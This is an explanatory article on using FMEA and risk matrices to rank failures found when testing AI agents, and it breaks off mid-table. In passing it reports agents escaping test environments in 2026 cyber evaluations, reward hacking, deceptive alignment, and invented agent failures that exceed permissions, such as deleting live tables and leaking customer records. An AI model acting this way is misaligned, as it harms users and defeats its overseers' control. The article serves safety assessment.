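# Risk matrices and FMEA risk priority numbers for ranking AI agent failures

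## What FMEA, risk priority numbers and risk matrices are

An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts on other software by sending messages, editing files or running commands for a user. Testers give agents tasks and watch for harmful or unauthorised actions. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A finding is a harmful or unauthorised behaviour that a tester sees, together with the evidence for it. A campaign of several hundred runs can produce dozens of findings, and the engineers may have time to fix only some of them before the agent goes into service, so the team needs to decide what order to fix them in.

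Safety engineers have had the same difficulty with aircraft, weapons and cars since the 1960s, and testers can borrow two of their tools. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways a system can fail, called failure modes, with the causes and effects of each, and rank them. Several findings may show the same failure mode. In the best-known form of ranking, analysts score each failure mode for severity (how bad the effect is), occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how likely the failure is to get past existing checks), then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN). A risk matrix is a grid of severity against likelihood, in which each cell carries a priority such as low, medium or high.

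### From aerospace to car making

Formal methods for analyzing what happens when a part breaks date from the early 1960s, when the aerospace industry's safety and reliability requirements began to make them necessary, according to the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) publication *Recommended Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Practices for Non-Automobile Applications* (2001). SAE published one of the earliest procedures in 1967. The US military followed in 1974 with MIL-STD-1629, a standard for ships, and revisions of that standard established the basic approach. By the 1980s FMEA was a normal part of design work, at least in aerospace.

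Ford brought the method into car making with a manual dated September 1988. The manual covered design FMEA, in which engineers consider how the product can fail, and process FMEA, in which they consider how the manufacturing steps can go wrong. Other American car makers and their suppliers contributed to the procedure, and SAE issued it as a recommended practice, J1739, in 1994. The RPN belongs to this automotive branch of FMEA. Its detection score suits a factory, where an inspector may or may not catch a bad weld before the car leaves the line.

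In June 1994 the US Secretary of Defense, William Perry, told his department to rely more on commercial practice, and the military standard, MIL-STD-1629, was among the documents marked for cancellation. A dealer's catalogue now lists *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980) as withdrawn. SAE wrote its 2001 guide as the successor and extended the method to software, which the 1980 revision had excluded. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) still cites the military standard.

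### The worksheet

FMEA is essentially a form to fill in. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the revision just mentioned, has analysts complete one line for each failure mode. The table shows the form's main columns, with an invented entry for a household boiler.

| Column | What the analyst enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
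| Item and function | The part, and what it is for | Relief valve; lets water out when the pressure passes a limit |
| Failure mode and causes | How it fails, and every probable independent cause | Stays shut; corrosion |
| Operating phase | When the failure occurs | Heating |
| Effects | On the item, on the next level up, on the whole system | No release; tank pressure climbs if the thermostat also fails; tank bursts |
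| Detection method | How an operator would notice | Pressure gauge |
| Compensating provisions | Design features or human actions that limit the effect | Automatic burner cut-off |
| Severity | One of four categories | I, catastrophic |

To fill in the failure mode column, analysts check each function against a short list of typical conditions, including premature operation, failure to stop at the right time, and degraded output. They judge severity by the worst consequence that could follow. Category I covers death or the loss of the weapon system. Category II covers severe injury, or damage that ends the mission. Category III covers minor injury, or minor damage that delays or degrades the mission. Category IV covers failures that only cause unscheduled repairs.

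The procedure has analysts treat each failure as the only one in the system, but the Department made an exception for failures that give the operator no sign. For these, analysts must also ask what a second failure would do in combination with the first. If the boiler's relief valve sticks shut, for example, it does no harm by itself, and nobody may notice until the thermostat fails too.

### Criticality analysis and the risk priority number

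A completed worksheet gives each failure a severity category, which is a coarse ranking. Criticality analysis refines it by adding probability, and engineers call the two together FMECA. The Department of Defense offered two ways of doing it. Where analysts lack failure rates, they place each failure mode in one of five levels, from "frequent" (more than 0.20 of the item's overall probability of failure during its operating time) down to "extremely unlikely" (less than 0.001). Where they have rates, they calculate a criticality number:

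C_m = β × α × λ_p × t

Here λ_p is the rate at which the part fails, α the fraction of those failures that occur in the given failure mode, β the probability that such a failure leads to the stated loss, and t the operating time. Suppose a pump fails 20 times per million hours, 30% of its failures are leaks, half of all leaks end the mission, and a mission lasts 10 hours. Then C_m = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.00002 × 10 = 0.00003, or three lost missions in every 100,000. The formula does not include severity, and analysts add up the C_m values for an item's failure modes only within the same severity category.

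An RPN differs on both counts. In the procedure that Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, describe as generic, analysts score severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and take the product:

RPN = S × O × D

On the usual ten-point scales, the RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000. A failure with S = 8, O = 3 and D = 5 has an RPN of 120. A high D means the failure is hard to catch, so a better alarm lowers the RPN even if the failure happens as often as before. In a criticality analysis, detection is described but not scored, so the same alarm changes the ranking only if analysts lower β or the severity category to reflect it.

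Writers use these names loosely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) associates the RPN with FMECA, although the 1980 military procedure for FMECA does not include one. Whether the analysts score detection is a safer guide to the method than the name they give it.

### The risk matrix

The 1980 procedure ends with a chart. Analysts plot each failure mode with severity along one axis and probability, or the criticality number, along the other, and the further a point lies along the diagonal from the origin, the more urgent the repair. A risk matrix is this chart with the continuous axis cut into bands and a priority written in each cell. A minimal one looks like this:

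| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Rare** | Low | Low | Medium |

The two axes match the way safety standards define risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Touzet and colleagues describe as the root of many international product-safety standards, defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. The Department of Defense aligned its severity categories with those of MIL-STD-882, its standard for system safety. UK officials use the same grid in the National Risk Register to plot the impact of threats such as pandemics and cyber attacks against their likelihood.

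The ranking then depends on where the makers of the grid draw the bands and which cells they call high. In the example above, somebody chose to give a rare catastrophe the same priority as a likely nuisance. A matrix can also rate the smaller of two risks higher, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008. The matrix has no axis for detection, so a team that cares whether its monitoring would stop a failure has to include that in likelihood, by estimating how often the failure happens and gets past the monitoring.

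### What arithmetic the scores allow

Both tools turn judgements into numbers or ranked labels, and the meaning of a sum or product depends on the kind of scale the numbers come from. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales into four kinds, according to how much you can change a scale's values without losing the information they record.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Arithmetic allowed | Everyday example |
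|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Counting cases; finding the most common label | Bus route numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Also comparing higher with lower; medians | Finishing places in a race |
| Interval | Order and equal steps, with an arbitrary zero | Also adding and subtracting; means | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, equal steps and a true zero | Also multiplying and dividing | Distance |

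Changing units shows the difference between the last two. Ten kilometres is twice as far as five, whether we measure in kilometres or miles. But 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so the ratio changes from 2 to 1.36. With race places, even the differences aren't meaningful, because the winner may beat the runner-up by a tenth of a second and the third runner by a minute.

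The scores for severity, occurrence and detection are ordinal. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, which is the basis of the standard objection to multiplying the three scores. This objection doesn't apply to the criticality number, because rates, fractions and hours are all on ratio scales, and their product is an expected number of losses. However, the Department of Defense acknowledged that analysts often supply these inputs by judgement, and therefore advised them to treat the results only as indicators of relative priority.

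### How far such scoring has reached AI

So far, researchers have mostly just proposed using FMEA for AI systems. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, collected more than 100 risk management strategies from other fields and mapped them onto systems that use large language models. They count FMECA among the practices that are uncommon or entirely new in AI. The usual formula for total risk multiplies the frequency of every possible bad event by its consequence and adds up the results. That requires a complete list of events, which nobody has for an open-ended AI system, so they favour qualitative methods that tolerate gaps. There is little evidence that the borrowed methods help. An earlier study applied the catalogue to one system that answers questions from stored documents, and rated 15% of the strategies as highly promising and not previously considered.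 However, that study dealt with false answers and assessed the catalogue as a whole, not FMECA in particular.

Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, give a sample FMEA entry. The component is a training method that rewards a model for outputs people rate highly. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for. They rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low, and conclude that the "extreme criticality score" justifies heavy investment. They give no figures, but on ten-point scales their ratings might come out as 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 out of 1,000. That is far from extreme, so their conclusion rests on the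 verbal ratings, not on a calculated score.

Other recent work focuses on the descriptive part of the worksheet. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that links failure modes to typical causes, observable signals and engineering controls. It adds failures in planning and action for agents, and failures in communication and in collective behaviour that no single agent shows for groups of agents. Failures in collective behaviour are hard for FMEA to handle. Shefa and Topcu, writing about engineered systems in general, judge the method ill-suited to failures that arise from unforeseen interactions between components, because analysts examine the parts one at a time.

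Engineers also use AI to carry out FMEA on ordinary machinery. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) says language models speed up worksheet writing, but lists inconsistent estimates of severity, occurrence and detection among their limitations and calls for human validation.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) checked the published safety frameworks of twelve developers of the most capable AI models against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. These frameworks are company policies on catastrophic risk. None of the twelve scored the severity or probability of its identified risks to prioritise them, and none defined acceptable risk as a product of severity and probability. Cohere and NVIDIA came closest. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low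 to very high, but does not rate the scenarios that lead to them. NVIDIA multiplies three scores, but Stelling and colleagues could see no link between the formula and any risk scenario. The review covers only public policies, so it would miss a company that ranks its test findings internally with an RPN.

NVIDIA's formula closely resembles the RPN. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as likelihood × severity × observability, on a scale from 1 to 64. Likelihood is a frequency score from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of a score for how long the hazard lasts and one for how fast it sets in. Observability is the sum of scores for how hard the hazard is to detect and to predict. Each of the four scores in these sums is 0.5, 1 or 2. The severity score does not measure how many people a hazard hurts or what it costs, so two hazards that differ a thousandfold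 in damage can get the same number. The paper's example entry, for a model that could spread disinformation, starts at 49 and falls to 5 once engineers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of requests and watermark the output. The scoring table cannot produce a 49, because the possible values jump from 48 to 64; perhaps the entry was meant only as a template.

Agents enter NVIDIA's scheme earlier, in a preliminary rating from 1 to 5. This rating is the highest of three scores, for intended use, capabilities and autonomy. An agent that acts without a user's approval gets a 5 whatever its purpose, and a 5 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee.

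## Listing the failures and scoring severity and occurrence

A test campaign leaves behind run logs, which record what the agent did at each step. Testers have to turn those logs into worksheet lines before anyone can score a failure. Take an invented team that tests a coding agent able to edit files, query databases, push changes to shared services and send messages. The team comes back with five findings, also invented:

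| Finding | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletes a live database table | Live and test databases have similar names, and the agent can write to both | A service stops while staff rebuild the data |
| B | Pushes an unreviewed change to a shared service | The deployment tool accepts changes without a review | Other teams' software breaks |
| C | Edits files outside the requested folder | The agent has write access to every folder | Staff trace and undo the stray edits |
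| D | Sends customer records to an outsider | The agent can attach any file to an outgoing message | Customers lose their privacy for good |
| E | Posts needless comments | The instructions give no rule on when to comment | Colleagues lose time reading them |

### From run logs to failure modes

Bug reports tend to mix a failure's mode, cause and effect. Separating them matters for scoring because severity measures how bad the effect is and occurrence measures how often the mode happens, while a repair usually acts on the cause.

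*AGENT-SAFETYBENCH* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms separately from failure modes, with eight categories of harm and ten failure modes across 2,000 test cases. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns 50%, and another would show that this is wrong. An agent that repeats the 50% without checking shows two failure modes (it fails to call a necessary tool, and it trusts a tool's result without validation) but only one effect, the spread of misinformation.

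Zhang and colleagues drew the ten modes partly from logs. They ran two models on every case, labelled the 4,000 records by hand as safe or unsafe, and then listed the modes using a method close to open coding, in which readers name categories as they read instead of starting from a fixed list. A team with a few dozen findings can use the same method in an afternoon.

The next step is to merge duplicate findings, and there may be many. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* describes an early-stage system for audit work that produced 10,453 findings in 220 runs. One monitor raised 10,057 of them (96%), all because the data extraction step applied an invoice template to every document, whatever its type. Those 10,057 findings count as a single failure mode.

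A workable rule is to merge findings that a single repair would remove. The team should choose the rule before scoring, because grouping changes the scores. For example, Finding B happened in 5% of runs. If the team split it evenly among four causes, each line would show 1.25% and look rarer than the whole, even though the agent had not changed.

Merging can also expose faults in the test set-up. In the audit system from *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 220 of the 243 findings rated critical came from a monitor that fired once in every run because documents seemed to be missing. The simulator had counted hidden files that macOS creates, so it expected 20 documents where only 10 existed. These findings belong on a list of repairs to the test set-up, which leaves only 23 critical findings to investigate.

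In the generic FMEA procedure of Shefa and Topcu, analysts list the system's functions, work out how each could fail, and then look for causes and effects. Testers who work from logs start with the failure and work backwards to the function, so a function that no test exercised never reaches the worksheet. They can close part of this gap by going through the agent's tools one at a time and adding a line for each damaging use that testing did not provoke, though they won't have a measured rate for those lines.

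Each line also needs the configuration in which the failure appeared and the conditions of the test. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* ties evidence to one exact configuration. When a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow changes, engineers should document the change and retest whatever it affects. Rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the computing environment and the judge, and a failure rate also shifts with the model that does the testing, so a rate recorded without these details can't be compared with next month's. For finding B, the team would write down the model version, the system prompt, the permissions of the deployment tool, the set of tasks and the date.

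### The four levels of AI-FMEA

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, by Rong Pan, Yili Hong and Min Xie, proposes an AI-FMEA that assigns each failure mode to one or more of four levels.

| Level | What goes wrong | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | A wrong prediction, an unsupported statement, a broken tool or interface | Validation, source checks, monitoring for drift |
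| 2. Operational loop | The agent picks the wrong tool, relies on stale memory, skips a check, retries without limit or stops too late | Validators, rollback, escalation to a person |
| 3. Agentic conduct | An action breaches authorisation, privacy, honesty or oversight | Minimal permissions, independent checks on each action, a kill switch |
| 4. Network and governance | Errors spread between agents, or handoffs lose information | Independent verification, circuit breakers |

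The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is the hardest to apply. At level 2 the analyst asks whether the agent carried out its own checks and stopping rules, and at level 3 whether its actions stayed within what it was permitted to do. An agent that skips its check of a database's name fails at level 2. If it then deletes the live table, it also fails at level 3.

A single incident can involve all four levels. Pan, Hong and Xie give the example of the 2026 cyber evaluations in which agents got out of their test environments and affected real systems. An agent found an open network path (level 1), kept going past the intended boundary (level 2) and acted on systems it had no authority to touch (level 3), while the people running the evaluation oversaw it too weakly (level 4).

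So the levels are better at organising causes and controls than at ranking failures. The AI-FMEA summary lists twelve modes without scores, and some of its rows are very broad. "Unsafe actions" has four typical causes: ambiguous instructions, excess permissions, a mistaken target and no means of undoing the action. Findings A, B and C would all fit in that row, and D probably would too. A team that used the twelve modes as its worksheet would merge most of the findings it wanted to rank. The row is more useful as a checklist. For finding C, for example, it prompts the team to ask whether the agent could have undone its edits.

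### Severity in words and in quantities

A severity score needs anchors, which are descriptions that tie each number to something a rater can recognise. Many scales use verbal anchors, such as the four levels that *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* adapts from the military standard MIL-STD-882E. A catastrophic failure compromises the integrity of the whole process, and automated processing must halt. A critical failure produces materially incorrect results or misses significant findings. A marginal failure leaves results degraded but usable, and a negligible one has minimal operational impact.

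Severity labels in words are quick to apply, and they suit fields like auditing, where people share an idea of what "material" means. Coding teams have no such shared idea, so engineers may disagree about whether a failure is marginal or critical. The audit study avoided this problem by attaching a severity to each monitor instead of having people rate individual failures. Fixed rules then sent critical findings to people and marginal ones to automatic tracking. This saved a lot of work, but it also led to a miscounted set of hidden files being rated critical 220 times.

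The alternative is to anchor scores in quantities. Our invented team measures severity in hours of repair work, and uses a second set of bands for percentages:

| Score | Severity: hours of repair work | Occurrence: share of runs that fail; detection: share of failures that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.1 | Under 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.003 to 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.3 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.03% |
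| 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.03 to 0.1% |
| 5 | 3 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.3% |
| 6 | 10 to 30 | 0.3 to 1% |
| 7 | 30 to 100 | 1 to 3% |
| 8 | 100 to 300 | 3 to 10% |
| 9 | 300 to 1,000 | 10 to 30% |
| 10 | Over 1,000 | Over 30% |

The bands rise in half-decade steps, so each band is about three times as wide as the one below it, and two steps make a factor of ten. The third column is used for both the occurrence and detection scores. Occurrence covers all failures, including those that existing checks catch. Detection is scored on the escape rate, the share of failures that existing checks do not stop before harm is done.

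When raters score severity in quantities such as repair hours, they can check a disagreement against how long the last repair took. But the hours are still a forecast. Testers usually run agents in a closed environment where nobody has to repair anything, so they have to estimate how long repairs would take after the same action in real use. That estimate depends on the deployment. Deleting a table creates almost no work in a practice database but weeks of work in a live one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) leaves impact out of its guidance because impact varies too much with the use and with the organisation's appetite for risk.

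Some harm can't be repaired, such as the leak of customer records to an outsider. The team's figure of 100,000 hours for finding D therefore has to convert legal costs, notifying customers, lost business and the harm to customers into hours of work. People can reasonably object to such a conversion, but scales in words also involve one. The military procedure of 1980 put death and the loss of a weapon system in the same category, which sets an unstated rate of exchange between them.

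### Worst credible or typical effect

The same failure mode can do much more damage in one case than in another, so the team has to decide which case to score. The 1980 military procedure uses the worst consequence, but this should be the worst credible consequence, because almost any failure leads to disaster if enough other things go wrong. One way to set the limit is to assume the damage seen in the logs plus one further ordinary mishap, such as an out-of-date backup.

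Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, combine the worst and the typical in one measure. A language model checks each task for broken rules, such as exposing personal data or running a destructive operation, and every violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The worst violation sets the weight for its task. The researchers then average these weights over the tasks that had any violation, multiply by the share of tasks with a violation, and subtract the result from 1:

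safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits only low-severity violations, in 4% of tasks, also scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look good on average.

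The choice matters a lot when the severity scale is wide. Suppose an agent deletes files it should have kept in 20 of 1,000 runs. In 18 of those runs, the files are scratch copies that take 2 hours to replace. In the other two, they are archives that take 1,500 hours to rebuild.

| Effect scored | Hours | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (median) | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 152 | 8 |
| Worst seen | 1,500 | 10 |

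The worst-case, typical and average severities are each correct for a different question, but the team will make errors if it pairs one with the wrong frequency. The 20 failures add up to 3,036 hours, or about 3 hours per run. Only the average severity gives that result when multiplied by 2%, the frequency of all deletions. The worst case multiplied by 2% gives 30 hours per run, ten times too much, and the typical case gives 0.04 hours, about 75 times too little.

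Splitting the line in two also works, with one line for scratch copies (severity 4, 1.8% of runs) and one for archives (severity 10, 0.2% of runs). This keeps the rare, severe failures from being averaged in with the rest, but each line is then based on fewer failures, with only two for archives.

An average is also risky when severity is heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic, which Pan, Hong and Xie consider common for agents. Without the two most severe runs in the sample, the average would have been 2 hours instead of 152. For rare and severe outcomes, testers may need to reason about what a failure could lead to, since the log may contain only mild cases.

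### Reversibility and breadth

Deleting a table can cost a hundred times more when there is no good backup. Raters commonly treat reversibility as a separate criterion. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a classification of agent failures, bases its ratings on four criteria: how widely the harm spreads, whether anyone can reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had when it failed, and whether someone could detect the failure before it caused harm. The paper presents its ratings as illustrative, and nobody has validated them.

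Using all four criteria to score severity in an FMEA would count some things twice. A failure that is hard to detect would get both a higher severity score and a high detection score, so the same property would raise the risk priority number twice. Autonomy has a similar problem, since an agent acting without approval is likely to have a high escape rate already. Reversibility and breadth belong in severity because they describe the effect.

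A severity scale in hours doesn't need separate criteria for whether a failure is reversible and how widely it spreads. A working backup might reduce a deletion from 2,000 hours to 4, which lowers its score from 10 to 5. A faulty change that breaks ten services counts for more hours than one that breaks a single service. A scale in words needs an explicit rule, because a rater can't tell from "critical" whether a reversible failure in every office is worse than a permanent one in a single office.

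Breadth can also be scored on its own axis. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* proposes scoring severity, probability and "scope/exposure", which covers how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. Its experiment scored only severity, because a single simulated system could not supply the other two, so there is no evidence yet on whether the extra axis improves the ranking. A team that scores breadth separately should take it out of the hours, for instance by counting only the hours for one service. The team must also state whether it multiplies the harm by the number of users.

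### Occurrence

Occurrence looks like the easiest score, since it is a count of failures divided by a count of runs. The sample still limits how much the answer means. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well, and for the invented findings the exact intervals are:

| Finding | Failures in 1,000 runs | Rate | 95% interval | Possible scores |
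|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2% | 0.02 to 0.72% | 3 to 6 |
| B | 50 | 5% | 3.7 to 6.5% | 8 |
| C | 400 | 40% | 37 to 43% | 10 |
| E | 200 | 20% | 18 to 23% | 9 |

A thousand runs are plenty for B, C and E. Finding A scores 5 in the table of bands, but its true rate could be as low as about a thirtieth of the interval's upper limit, and the interval covers four different scores. Only more runs would narrow it. Since A is the kind of failure people care about most, the interval is worth recording beside the score.

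The choice of denominator matters as much as the size of the sample. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* illustrates this with self-driving cars in California, where companies had to report each time a car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported 224 such events and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo had driven much farther, so its rate was 0.083 events per 1,000 miles, about a seventh of Zoox's 0.593. For agents, the denominator could be runs, hours of work or tool calls, but most published collections of agent incidents include none of these.

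Testers can also inflate the failure rate by running each task 50 times and counting it as failed if the agent fails at least once. A failure that happens in 0.2% of runs will appear at least once in 50 runs with probability 1 − 0.998^50, or 9.5%, which would raise finding A's occurrence score from 5 to 8. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this flaw in a published comparison of attacks on language models. One method got credit if any of 392 sampled responses succeeded, while its rival got a single response per prompt. With 392 tries, an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

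The intervals above also assume that runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs were 20 tasks, each repeated 50 times, and both deletions in finding A came from the same task. The agent would then be failing in 4% of runs on that task, and perhaps never on the others. The effective sample size would be nearer 20 than 1,000. The car data had a similar problem, because Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. When Pan, Hong and Xie widened their margins of error to allow for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change.

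Finally, somebody or something has to decide whether each run contains the failure, and large campaigns often give that job to another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues write out the effect of its mistakes. If r is the true rate, h the share of real failures that the judge flags and f the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, then on average

measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r)

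In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The measured failure rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

The judge's errors distort the measured rates of rare failures far more. Finding A occurs in 0.2% of runs. If a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998, or about 1.2%. That is six times the true rate, and it makes the occurrence score two points too high. Most of the flagged runs are false alarms, but there would be only about a dozen in 1,000 runs, so a person can read them all. Reading them won't recover the failures that the judge missed.

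### When no run fails

When no runs fail, dividing failures by runs gives an estimated failure rate of zero, which is unsafe to rely on. Small medical trials have the same problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, and how many patients they followed and for how long, before drawing conclusions from "no serious adverse effects were seen". Likewise, a team that sees no leaks in its logs would want to know whether the logs cover every route by which data could leave.

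The number of runs then puts a ceiling on the true rate. Suppose the agent fails with probability p in each run, independently. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we look for the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for p gives the exact bound that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive for early trials of new treatments:

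p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A simpler form follows if we take logarithms instead. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have less than a 5% chance. The half-decade scale makes the consequence easy to read off:

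| Runs without a failure | Rule of three | Exact bound | Highest occurrence score still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% | 9 |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.299% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02995% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.002996% | 1 |

A team needs about 100,000 runs without a failure to justify an occurrence score of 1 by testing alone. The approximation behind this figure is poor for very small samples, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples of more than 30 patients.

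The exact formula also lets a team choose its confidence level and plan a test. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If researchers add a protective treatment and none of seven patients loses hearing, they can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is now below 31%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs, testers need 2,995 runs without a failure.

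Even a long clean record can mislead once an agent is widely used. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs has a 99% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000 runs, but will happen about ten times in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to close this gap by estimating, for each test query, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so they can be projected to larger volumes. The paper reports useful forecasts for up to a thousand times more queries than were tested, for behaviours that include help with dangerous chemical synthesis.

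### Why a hunted rate is not a rate in ordinary use

All these calculations assume that the runs resemble the agent's future work. Testers often choose runs that don't, as in red teaming, where people or models search for inputs that make a system misbehave and drop lines of attack that lead nowhere. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. If testers try variations on a trick until the agent leaks a file, and then report 30 leaks in 100 attempts, the 30% depends on the testers' persistence as much as on the agent.

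Chouldechova and colleagues would have the team define the population a rate refers to by stating the attackers' goals, the conditions they work under, and what counts as success. The 30% could be a fair estimate for skilled attackers who know the trick, but it doesn't apply to employees who ask the agent to tidy a folder. If the team has no such population in mind, red teaming still works as an "existence proof" that the failure is possible, and its results belong on the worksheet as failure modes with no rate.

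In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested ways to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. They took recorded ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. Other models graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real conversations and compared the rates. For comparison, they also tested prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave.

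When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, results on the selected difficult prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, little better than chance. Simulated ordinary use predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

Forecasts from simulated use were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, an error of one or two scores on a half-decade scale. The largest miss was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training signal. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21, so the invented team would have scored occurrence as 1 instead of 4. Across all 20 categories, the method did not beat simply assuming that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues mostly studied chat, and they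 expect agents to be harder to simulate, because an agent's next step depends on the state of outside software, which the simulation has to imitate.

Drug regulators also distinguish between reports and rates. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale, but nobody knows how many cases go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance explicitly advises companies against using these reports to assign a side effect to a frequency category. For an effect known only from such reports, the guidance advises applying the rule of three to the patients in the original trials. That can overstate how common the effect is, because it uses an upper limit in place of an estimate.

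### The five findings with their scores

Suppose that the invented team drew the 1,000 runs for findings A, B, C and E from ordinary tasks. Finding D has a different history. A human tester saw the agent send customer records to an outsider once, while looking for trouble, and 1,000 reruns of the same task produced no repeat. The team's figures and scores are:

| Finding | Failures in 1,000 runs | Escape rate | Hours of repair work | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
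|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Deletes a live database table | 2 | 50% | 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| B. Pushes an unreviewed change | 50 | 5% | 200 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C. Edits files outside the folder | 400 | 50% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| D. Sends customer records to an outsider | 0 (seen once by a human tester) | 50% | 100,000 | 10 | Disputed | 10 |
| E. Posts needless comments | 200 | 20% | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

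Findings A and D both have severity 10, even though D would cost fifty times as much as A, because the top band has no upper limit.

The engineers can defend several occurrence scores for D. One may take the record of zero failures in 1,000 runs at face value and give it a 1. Another may add half a failure and one run, the correction Williams and colleagues use to keep their ratios finite when a count is zero. That gives 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%, and a score of 4. A cautious engineer may use the exact upper bound of 0.299% and give it a 5. The assumed rates behind the 1 and the 5 differ by at least a factor of thirty, for a failure whose harm the team estimates at 100,000 hours.

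The tester's sighting shows that the failure rate is above zero, at least in the configuration the tester used, but it doesn't give an estimate of the rate because the number of attempts is unknown. The reruns have a known number of attempts, but they cover only one task, and the tester may have done something that the log didn't capture. Choosing among the scores depends on how a team ought to treat rare catastrophes in general, which further analysis of these 1,000 runs can't determine.

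## Scoring detection

A high detection score means that a failure is hard to catch, but people often read it the other way round because the name suggests that higher is better. A rater who thinks 9 means good monitoring will give a well-hidden failure a 2, which lowers its rank. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, avoid the problem by calling the factor "lack of detectability". Writing the escape rate beside the score also helps, since "5% of failures escape" is unambiguous.

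Some teams drop the detection factor. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, for example, replaces it with exposure. A team that keeps it has to define what counts as detecting a failure.

### When a catch counts

| When someone or something catches the failure | Example: the agent deletes a live table | Caught or escaped? |
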